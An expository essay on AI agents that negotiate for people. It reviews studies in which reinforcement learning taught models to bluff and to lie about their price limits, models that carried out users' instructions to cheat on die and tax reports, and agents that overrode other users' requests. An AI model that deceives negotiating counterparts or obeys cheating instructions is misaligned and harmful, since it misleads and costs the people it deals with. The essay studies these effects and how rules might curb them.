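The agents began feigning interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could "concede" them later. One agent cared only about two hats but first demanded the books as well. It then gave up the books and got the hats, for a perfect score. This bluff wasted nothing, since the person got every item the agent had no use for.

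Hard bargaining led to fewer deals with people, however. The toughest version, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, reached a deal with people 57.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the version that only imitated. It scored an average of 4.6 out of 10, about the same as the imitator's 4.7, but its human partners averaged 4.2, compared with 5.8 for the imitator's partners. When practicing against the fixed partner, by contrast, the toughest version had reached more deals than the imitator.

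In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao and colleagues trained agents that started with no language but could send each other symbols with no fixed meaning, a form of cheap talk. When each agent was rewarded only for its own gain, the symbols didn't help. The agents secured 0.75 of the joint reward with them and 0.77 without them. Agents rewarded for the joint result learned to use the symbols and secured 0.99. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that this agrees with Crawford and Sobel's theory.

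Language models, by contrast, use words that already have meanings, and other models tend to give those words some credence. A trained agent can therefore start misleading its opponents immediately.

### Training one side

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, in the game where their untrained agents had almost always reached a deal. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. Honesty didn't affect the reward. The model played each negotiation 16 times, and the software ranked the attempts by reward and made the choices in the higher-ranked ones more likely. The researchers used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of each update in different ways.

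They then had the trained and untrained models negotiate over the same goods with the same limits, about 320 times per condition. A language model again rated honesty from 0 to 4.

Training only the buyer, which knew both sides' price limits, moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus and lowered its honesty by 0.35 points. Training only the seller, which in this case knew both limits, moved the price in the seller's favour by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The seller's honesty fell by 0.44 points with GRPO and 0.72 with CISPO. The training goods cost only a few dollars, but prices shifted in the same direction for goods worth thousands.

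The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The deal rate also fell, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. As before, each item had a price that suited every possible pair of limits, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can't explain the lost deals.

### Training both sides

In the self-play runs, a single model learned both roles by bargaining against itself. When both limits were hidden, prices rose by 15% of the surplus with GRPO and 23% with CISPO, compared with two untrained copies. The two trained bluffs therefore did not cancel out, since that would have left prices about where they were.

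The trained pair also made fewer deals. With CISPO and both limits hidden, they secured 8 percentage points less of the available surplus. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller gained 15 points but the buyer lost 22, so the share they secured together fell from 90% to 83%.

The paper's detailed results show a loss of up to 14 points when a seller trained in self-play faced an untrained buyer and both limits were hidden, although the main text attributes this loss to joint training. A second trained agent therefore reduced the loss here, whereas in the sealed-offer theory a second bluffer increases it.

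A firm that bought as often as it sold would lose about 4 points per negotiation, on average, if both sides used the CISPO model and both limits were hidden. But it would be reluctant to give up its trained seller alone. Against an untrained buyer, that seller gained 13 points while the buyer lost 27. (The 4-point figure is a calculation from the published results.)

These runs show that training both agents for private gain can destroy surplus, but not how much would be lost in other settings. They used only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and one protocol, with simultaneous offers. Each negotiation was also a one-off, so a bad reputation couldn't hurt an agent later.

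The ranking step may also have exaggerated the losses. To illustrate, suppose a modest demand always earns 50% of the surplus, while a bold one earns 55% six times in ten and otherwise nothing. The bold demand earns only 33% on average, but it outranks the modest one in most comparisons, so training on ranks would favour it. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues retrained the buyer without ranks, price and honesty shifted in the same direction, but by less. They don't report this check for sellers or for self-play.

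### Polite messages and aggressive offers

To test how much the agents' messages mattered, Miceli-Barone and colleagues suppressed them and let the agents see only each other's prices. With the CISPO seller that had trained alone, the deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% when only the buyer knew both limits, and from 76% to 30% when only the seller did. In the second case, the deals still made favoured the seller about as strongly as before.

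The seller seems to have secured the high price through its offers and persuaded buyers to accept it through its messages. But it had never trained without messages, which may explain some of the collapse.

When the buyer knew both limits, the CISPO-trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared without messages, but the GRPO-trained buyer's price stayed the same.

The messages could be bland. In one negotiation over salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. Two untrained copies agreed on $5.84. When two copies from the CISPO self-play run negotiated, the seller opened by saying it wanted a fair price that would benefit both sides, and asked for $7.00. They settled at $6.50, which was above the buyer's limit. Little in that opening message would have violated a ban on false statements, because the pressure came from the asking price.

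### A reward that favours closing the deal

Training doesn't always make deals rarer. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning to train them against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most cases but lowered the deal rate in six of eight combinations of model size, role and opponent. Reinforcement learning largely reversed both effects. The table shows two of the agents against GPT-4.1. The last column, calculated from the other two, counts failed deals as zero.

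| Agent and stage | Worthwhile deals made | Own share in completed deals | Own average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller, untrained | 97% | 39% | 38% |
| 14B seller, after imitation | 49% | 51–68% | 25–34% |
| 14B seller, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 40% | 40% |
| 8B buyer, untrained | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| 8B buyer, after imitation | 70% | 41% | 28% |
| 8B buyer, after reinforcement learning | 70% | 20% | 14% |

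(The range for the 14B seller after imitation is the one reported for trained sellers across all price levels.)

Imitation made the 14B seller so selective that half of its worthwhile deals failed and its principal ended up worse off. The 8B buyer started out so weak that imitation improved both its deal rate and its share.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the agents were rewarded. An agent earned up to 1.5 points for usable messages and consistent offers, plus its share of the surplus if it made a deal. It earned no surplus points for walking away or for making a deal at a loss. An agent therefore never scored worse by accepting a bad price than by refusing it, and it scored better if the price was tolerable.

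When no worthwhile deal existed, the 8B seller should have refused to deal. Against o3-mini, an OpenAI model it had not faced in training, it made a deal anyway in 4% of these cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for deals made at a loss.

Their explanation fits the 14B seller well, since it earned more by closing nearly every deal with a 40% share than by closing half of them with a higher share. It fits the 8B buyer less well, because that agent gave up half of its share without making any more deals, so its reward for surplus fell too.

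These runs show that a small detail of the reward can determine whether an agent walks away too often or too rarely. Only one side learned, so we can't tell from them how two trained agents would behave against each other.

### Larger models

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer against an untrained copy of itself. The buyer received its share of the surplus as a reward if it made a deal, nothing if it didn't, and a penalty of 1 if it offered more than its budget.

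The buyer first learned to open with lower offers. Between the 12th and 20th of 60 training steps, it opened so low that the seller kept walking away, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers, and the deal rate recovered. Later it lowered them again but kept the seller negotiating, and still closed about 90% of deals.

By the end of training, the buyer had also learned to lie about its limit. With a budget of $56 for a beauty product, it opened at $10, rose to $30 and said it could "go no higher". The seller accepted. The untrained model had opened at $50 and paid the full $56.

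Against the kind of seller it had trained with, the buyer closed 92% of deals, up from 73% before training, and took 84% of the surplus in them. Training one agent for private gain can therefore increase the total surplus, at least if the agent negotiated poorly before training and its opponent doesn't adapt.

GPT-5.4 was a stronger seller and harder to bargain down. The trained buyer closed 75% of deals against it, while an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer's average reward was still more than twice as high, at 0.41 compared with 0.18. These figures imply that the seller's average share of the surplus was about 34% against the trained buyer and 73% against the untrained one. The buyer's principal would prefer the trained agent even though more deals fail, and the seller's principal would have a strong reason to train its own agent.

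The reward can also penalise an impasse. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters to act as sellers, negotiating contracts with 7 to 10 terms. A seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on how good the contract was for its side, and −0.3 for no deal. Even the worst possible contract therefore scored higher than no deal.

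The trained sellers negotiated against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, neither of which was used in training. For the 12B and 31B sellers, the effect on total value depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model. At the lower rate, about nine tenths of the seller's gain came out of the buyer's share, and the total barely changed. At three times that rate, only about half of the gain did, and the total rose slightly.

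This is better news for integrative trade than the single-price experiments might suggest. But the comparison covers only negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training, so it leaves out any value lost to new impasses. Each version was also trained only once, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two rates.

The sellers trained at the higher rate usually proposed most of the contract in their first message, while untrained sellers rarely did. Tabacof and Joglekar can't tell whether this caused the gains. It would be useful to know, because an opening proposal that covers many terms can reveal the seller's priorities to the other side or misrepresent them.

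Both studies kept the opponents fixed during training. Two large models trained by bargaining against each other might get past the deadlock, as the 30B buyer did, or they might remain in it because neither would have a fixed opponent to learn from.

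## Agents that traded for real people, and what people asked of them

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded the belongings of the company's employees. In most experiments with AI agents, researchers invent the principals and assign their limits. Here, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, first interviewed 69 people at the San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person had a budget of $100. Agents running on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without checking anything with their principals.

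Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, and people exchanged the goods afterwards. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

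### Asking for a tough agent

Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to their colleagues, while one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read all the interviews and identified who had asked for aggressive bargaining. The table compares the effect of those instructions with that of a stronger model.

| | Chance of selling an item | Price when selling | Price when buying |
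|---|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku | +6.6 points (not significant) | +$2.68 | −$2.45 |
| Aggressive instructions | +5.2 points (not significant) | +$0.95 (not significant) | +$0.56 (not significant) |

The average price was about $20, so Opus saved or earned the people it represented more than a tenth of the price. In the table, which adjusts for asking prices, aggressive instructions brought no measurable gain. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher on average. The asking price may therefore have mattered more than the tone, although these sellers may just have owned better things.

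This is weak evidence that tough instructions are harmless. People chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. The estimate for sales is also imprecise, with a published p-value that implies a 95% range from about 8 points fewer sales to 18 points more, so a moderate increase in failed deals is possible. And Anthropic didn't try to make its market competitive, whereas the MIT event was a competition, and other agents there walked away from a ruthless one.

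Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that instructions matter. In their experimental marketplace, people wrote the prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. According to Qian and colleagues, the outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly. Liang and Xu point out that the agents all used the same model, so differences between the people they represented carried over into the results and grew. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with this one. The two may be compatible, because Anthropic only sorted instructions into aggressive and not aggressive, and prompts can differ in many other ways.

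The finding of Imas and co-authors also weakens the argument that bluffs are easy to discount when agents share a model. If each principal's prompt changes how its agent bargains, two copies of the same model may exaggerate by different amounts. (This is an inference, since the accounts of the study concern outcomes and not the size of each bluff.)

### What Project Deal can't measure

The clearest differences in Project Deal are shifts of value from one person to another. A Haiku agent sold one owner's broken folding bike for $38 in one run, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

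We can't tell how much value the agents lost by failing to agree. Most of the more than 500 listed items went unsold, and any one of them could have gone unsold because two agents bluffed until the negotiation failed or because nobody wanted it. To separate these cases, we would need to know the most that each participant would have paid for each item. The ten-minute interviews covered what people were looking for and what they would pay, but they were too short for anyone to price every listing. Sellers stated minimum prices, though some may have exaggerated them to their own agents.

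Anthropic also had no run in which the agents had to be honest, so the other runs have no honest baseline. The agents may not have bluffed very hard. In the all-Opus version of the bike sale, the buyer's agent said in its first post that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75, and they settled at $65. A calculating seller that believed the buyer would spend the full $100 on a bike would have asked for more.

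Asking the participants doesn't help much either. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents' deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. If people don't notice that a weaker agent got them worse prices, they are even less likely to notice a deal that never happened. Principals may therefore see little need for a rule against bluffing, even if bluffing costs them a lot.

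### Agents that don't know what their principals want

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled follow-up market. Employees at six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and struck deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

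Participants also ranked ten books by how much each one interested them, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the ones their agents made. Agents ranked the same book higher as their principals did in 61% of pairs. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would be right 50% of the time. Out of 45 possible pairs, the agents got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing.

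The agents traded well with what they knew, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. As in Project Deal, an agent's model affected how well it negotiated more than its instructions did.

Project Swap therefore offers another explanation for lost value. Suppose two people each hold a book that the other would prefer, and each agent judges its principal's preference correctly 61% of the time. If both agents are completely honest and swap only when both expect their principals to gain, they make this swap 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61). The other 63% of worthwhile swaps fail, and nobody has bluffed. The agents also make mistakes in the other direction. If both people already hold the book they prefer, both agents wrongly agree to swap 15% of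 the time. (The example is an illustration. Real agents probably do better when a person strongly prefers one book.)

The same thing can happen with prices. Suppose the firm would pay 100 for the used machine, but its agent has misunderstood the firm's needs and believes the limit is 75. The agent honestly says it can't pay more than 75, the owner needs 80, and the sale fails. Someone who compared the transcript with the firm's true limit would probably count the agent's claim as a bluff. A longer interview with the firm might save the sale by correcting the agent's mistake, but a rule of full disclosure wouldn't, because the agent would disclose the wrong number.

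An agent that knows too little about its user can also make deals that look like successes. One Project Deal participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic took this partly as a sign of how well the agent had guessed his taste, but he probably wouldn't have bought a second one himself. The sale still counts as one of the 186 deals. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a formal test of agents that bargain for fictional users, also concluded that an agreement doesn't show that the agent represented its user faithfully.

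Poor coordination is another possible cause of loss. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Of these problems, only the unsupported claims closely resemble bluffing. Requiring agents to read their messages before placing the group order rescued more failed orders than simply trying again, an effect that a ban on lying would not have had.

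Bluffing may be a bigger problem in other markets than it was in the book market. The participants there were colleagues who wanted to give their books away, so their agents had little reason to hide anything. A firm negotiating a supply contract usually knows its costs well and can state its limit to its agent in one line, so misunderstanding is less likely. The firm also has more to gain from bluffing.

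The two causes can also overlap. A principal who worries that their agent will concede too much may give it a false limit. The agent then doesn't know what the principal would accept, but only because the principal has bluffed to it.

### Automated deals with suppliers

The stakes are higher in the supplier deals that Walmart and others already leave to negotiating agents. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article from PYMNTS, reports that these contracts are binding and that no human team could handle so many. Some of these agreements may not have existed without automation, which would then have created surplus even if the agents bluff. For example, a small supplier could gain from an imperfect negotiation if nobody had time to renegotiate its contract.

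Companies and software vendors have most reason to publish figures such as savings or the share of suppliers that signed, but these would not measure the value lost to bluffing. One company's saving could simply be its supplier's loss, and neither figure shows how many of the failed deals would have benefited both companies.

### How people tell an agent to cheat

Whether agents bluff depends partly on what the people they act for ask of them, and people can get dishonest behaviour without explicitly asking for it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per point reported, so someone who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 gained four cents.

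In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Depending on the version, those who used the program wrote a rule for each possible roll, chose one of three sets of examples for it to learn from, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
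| Wrote a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results among those who did. People seem more willing to cheat when they don't have to spell out how. But only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have produced a figure of about 14%, close to the 15% observed. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories, so careless choices are unlikely to fully explain them.

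Telling a negotiating agent to "get the best price you can" works much like the dial, because the principal names a goal and leaves the agent to decide whether to lie. A principal who would never write "claim that we can't go above 85" might be content with an agent that makes that claim.

People were more restrained when they wrote instructions in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent, they classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. They didn't clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. In a later experiment, people could under-report earnings to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They told machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

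The larger difference was in how often agents followed instructions to cheat fully. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of these instructions, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95% of them in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. These models are now old, so the rates may be different today. When the instructions asked for honesty, human agents and models both nearly always complied.

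Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings that a platform might add: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They placed each one either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the principal's message. GPT-4 responded to all six combinations. In the die task, the other three models still mostly cheated unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the principal's message. A platform trying to stop false claims about limits would probably need equally specific wording, and would have to control the end of the agent's prompt.

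### Choosing agents and delegating in secret

In another study, Köbis and colleagues showed people the past reports of several agents and let them pick one. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had earlier found something similar, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* recounts. Their agents decided how much of the principals' money to give away, and principals tended to pick the agents that gave least.

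But delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors* found more cooperation when artificial agents acted for people in a game where the whole group may lose if members contribute too little. The payoffs may explain the difference. A person who cheats on a die roll takes money from the experimenter and risks nothing, while a selfish group member may share in the group's loss. A bluffing negotiator is between the two, because the bluff may win a better price or lose the sale.

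People may also hide that they are using an agent. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other side couldn't tell. Hidden delegation didn't reduce payoffs, which averaged 0.71 on the study's index when it was possible and 0.69 when people knew they were dealing with a person. But a rule that bound only AI agents would be easy to escape if a principal could pass its agent off as a person.

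### A test of a rule that binds both sides

These experiments show what people ask of their own agent, but not what they would choose if the same rule also bound the other side's agent. The answers could easily differ. Someone who tells an agent to bluff might still vote for a rule against bluffing, because in the sealed-offer game a principal loses money if only their own agent is honest, but both principals gain on average if both agents are.

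A suitable experiment would give each principal a limit, pay them according to the result, and let them write their agent's instructions. The two sides' limits should come from overlapping ranges, so that some pairs have no worthwhile deal and a bluff can be believed. Each round of delay should reduce the payoffs. The researchers would have some pairs bargain with no rule, some under a ban on false statements, and some under verified disclosure with a fixed split.

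In other pairs, each principal would vote privately on the rule, which would apply only if both voted for it. Half would vote before learning their limits and half afterwards, because theory predicts that some of the principals with the most to gain from trade will change their minds after learning them. The researchers should also ask whether each principal would keep its own agent honest if the other agent were free to lie. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish people who like bluffing from people who are only afraid of being honest when the other side isn't.

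The vote would need many participants. In Sopher and Sopher's experiment with people, the share of pairs that joined the disclosure scheme was only 6 percentage points lower when they already knew their limits. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take roughly 1,000 pairs in each group. (This figure and the next assume independent negotiations, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.)

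The researchers should record false claims, disclosures and completed deals separately, as *Trilemma* (2026) does in a study of agents that have to fill jobs while keeping personal information confidential. *Trilemma* identifies false claims by what an agent leads the other to believe, without trying to establish intent. This is practical for language models, but it would also count false claims from an agent that had misunderstood its own principal. To separate bluffs from misunderstandings, the researchers could give half of the agents their principal's exact limit and have the other half learn about it in a short chat like those in Project Swap. If a rule saved deals in the first half, those deals would otherwise have failed because of bluffing or shading. The gap between the two halves would show how much value the agents lose by not knowing the exact limit.

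Measuring failed deals would be easier than running the vote, since researchers can replay the same negotiations under each rule, as Anthropic replayed its trading floors. If 6% of worthwhile deals fail without a rule, as in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, researchers would need about 750 worthwhile negotiations per rule to detect a fall to 3%. But principals should write new instructions for each rule. Principals who knew that their agents could no longer lie might give them lower limits or tell them to say nothing, and a replay with the old instructions would miss that.
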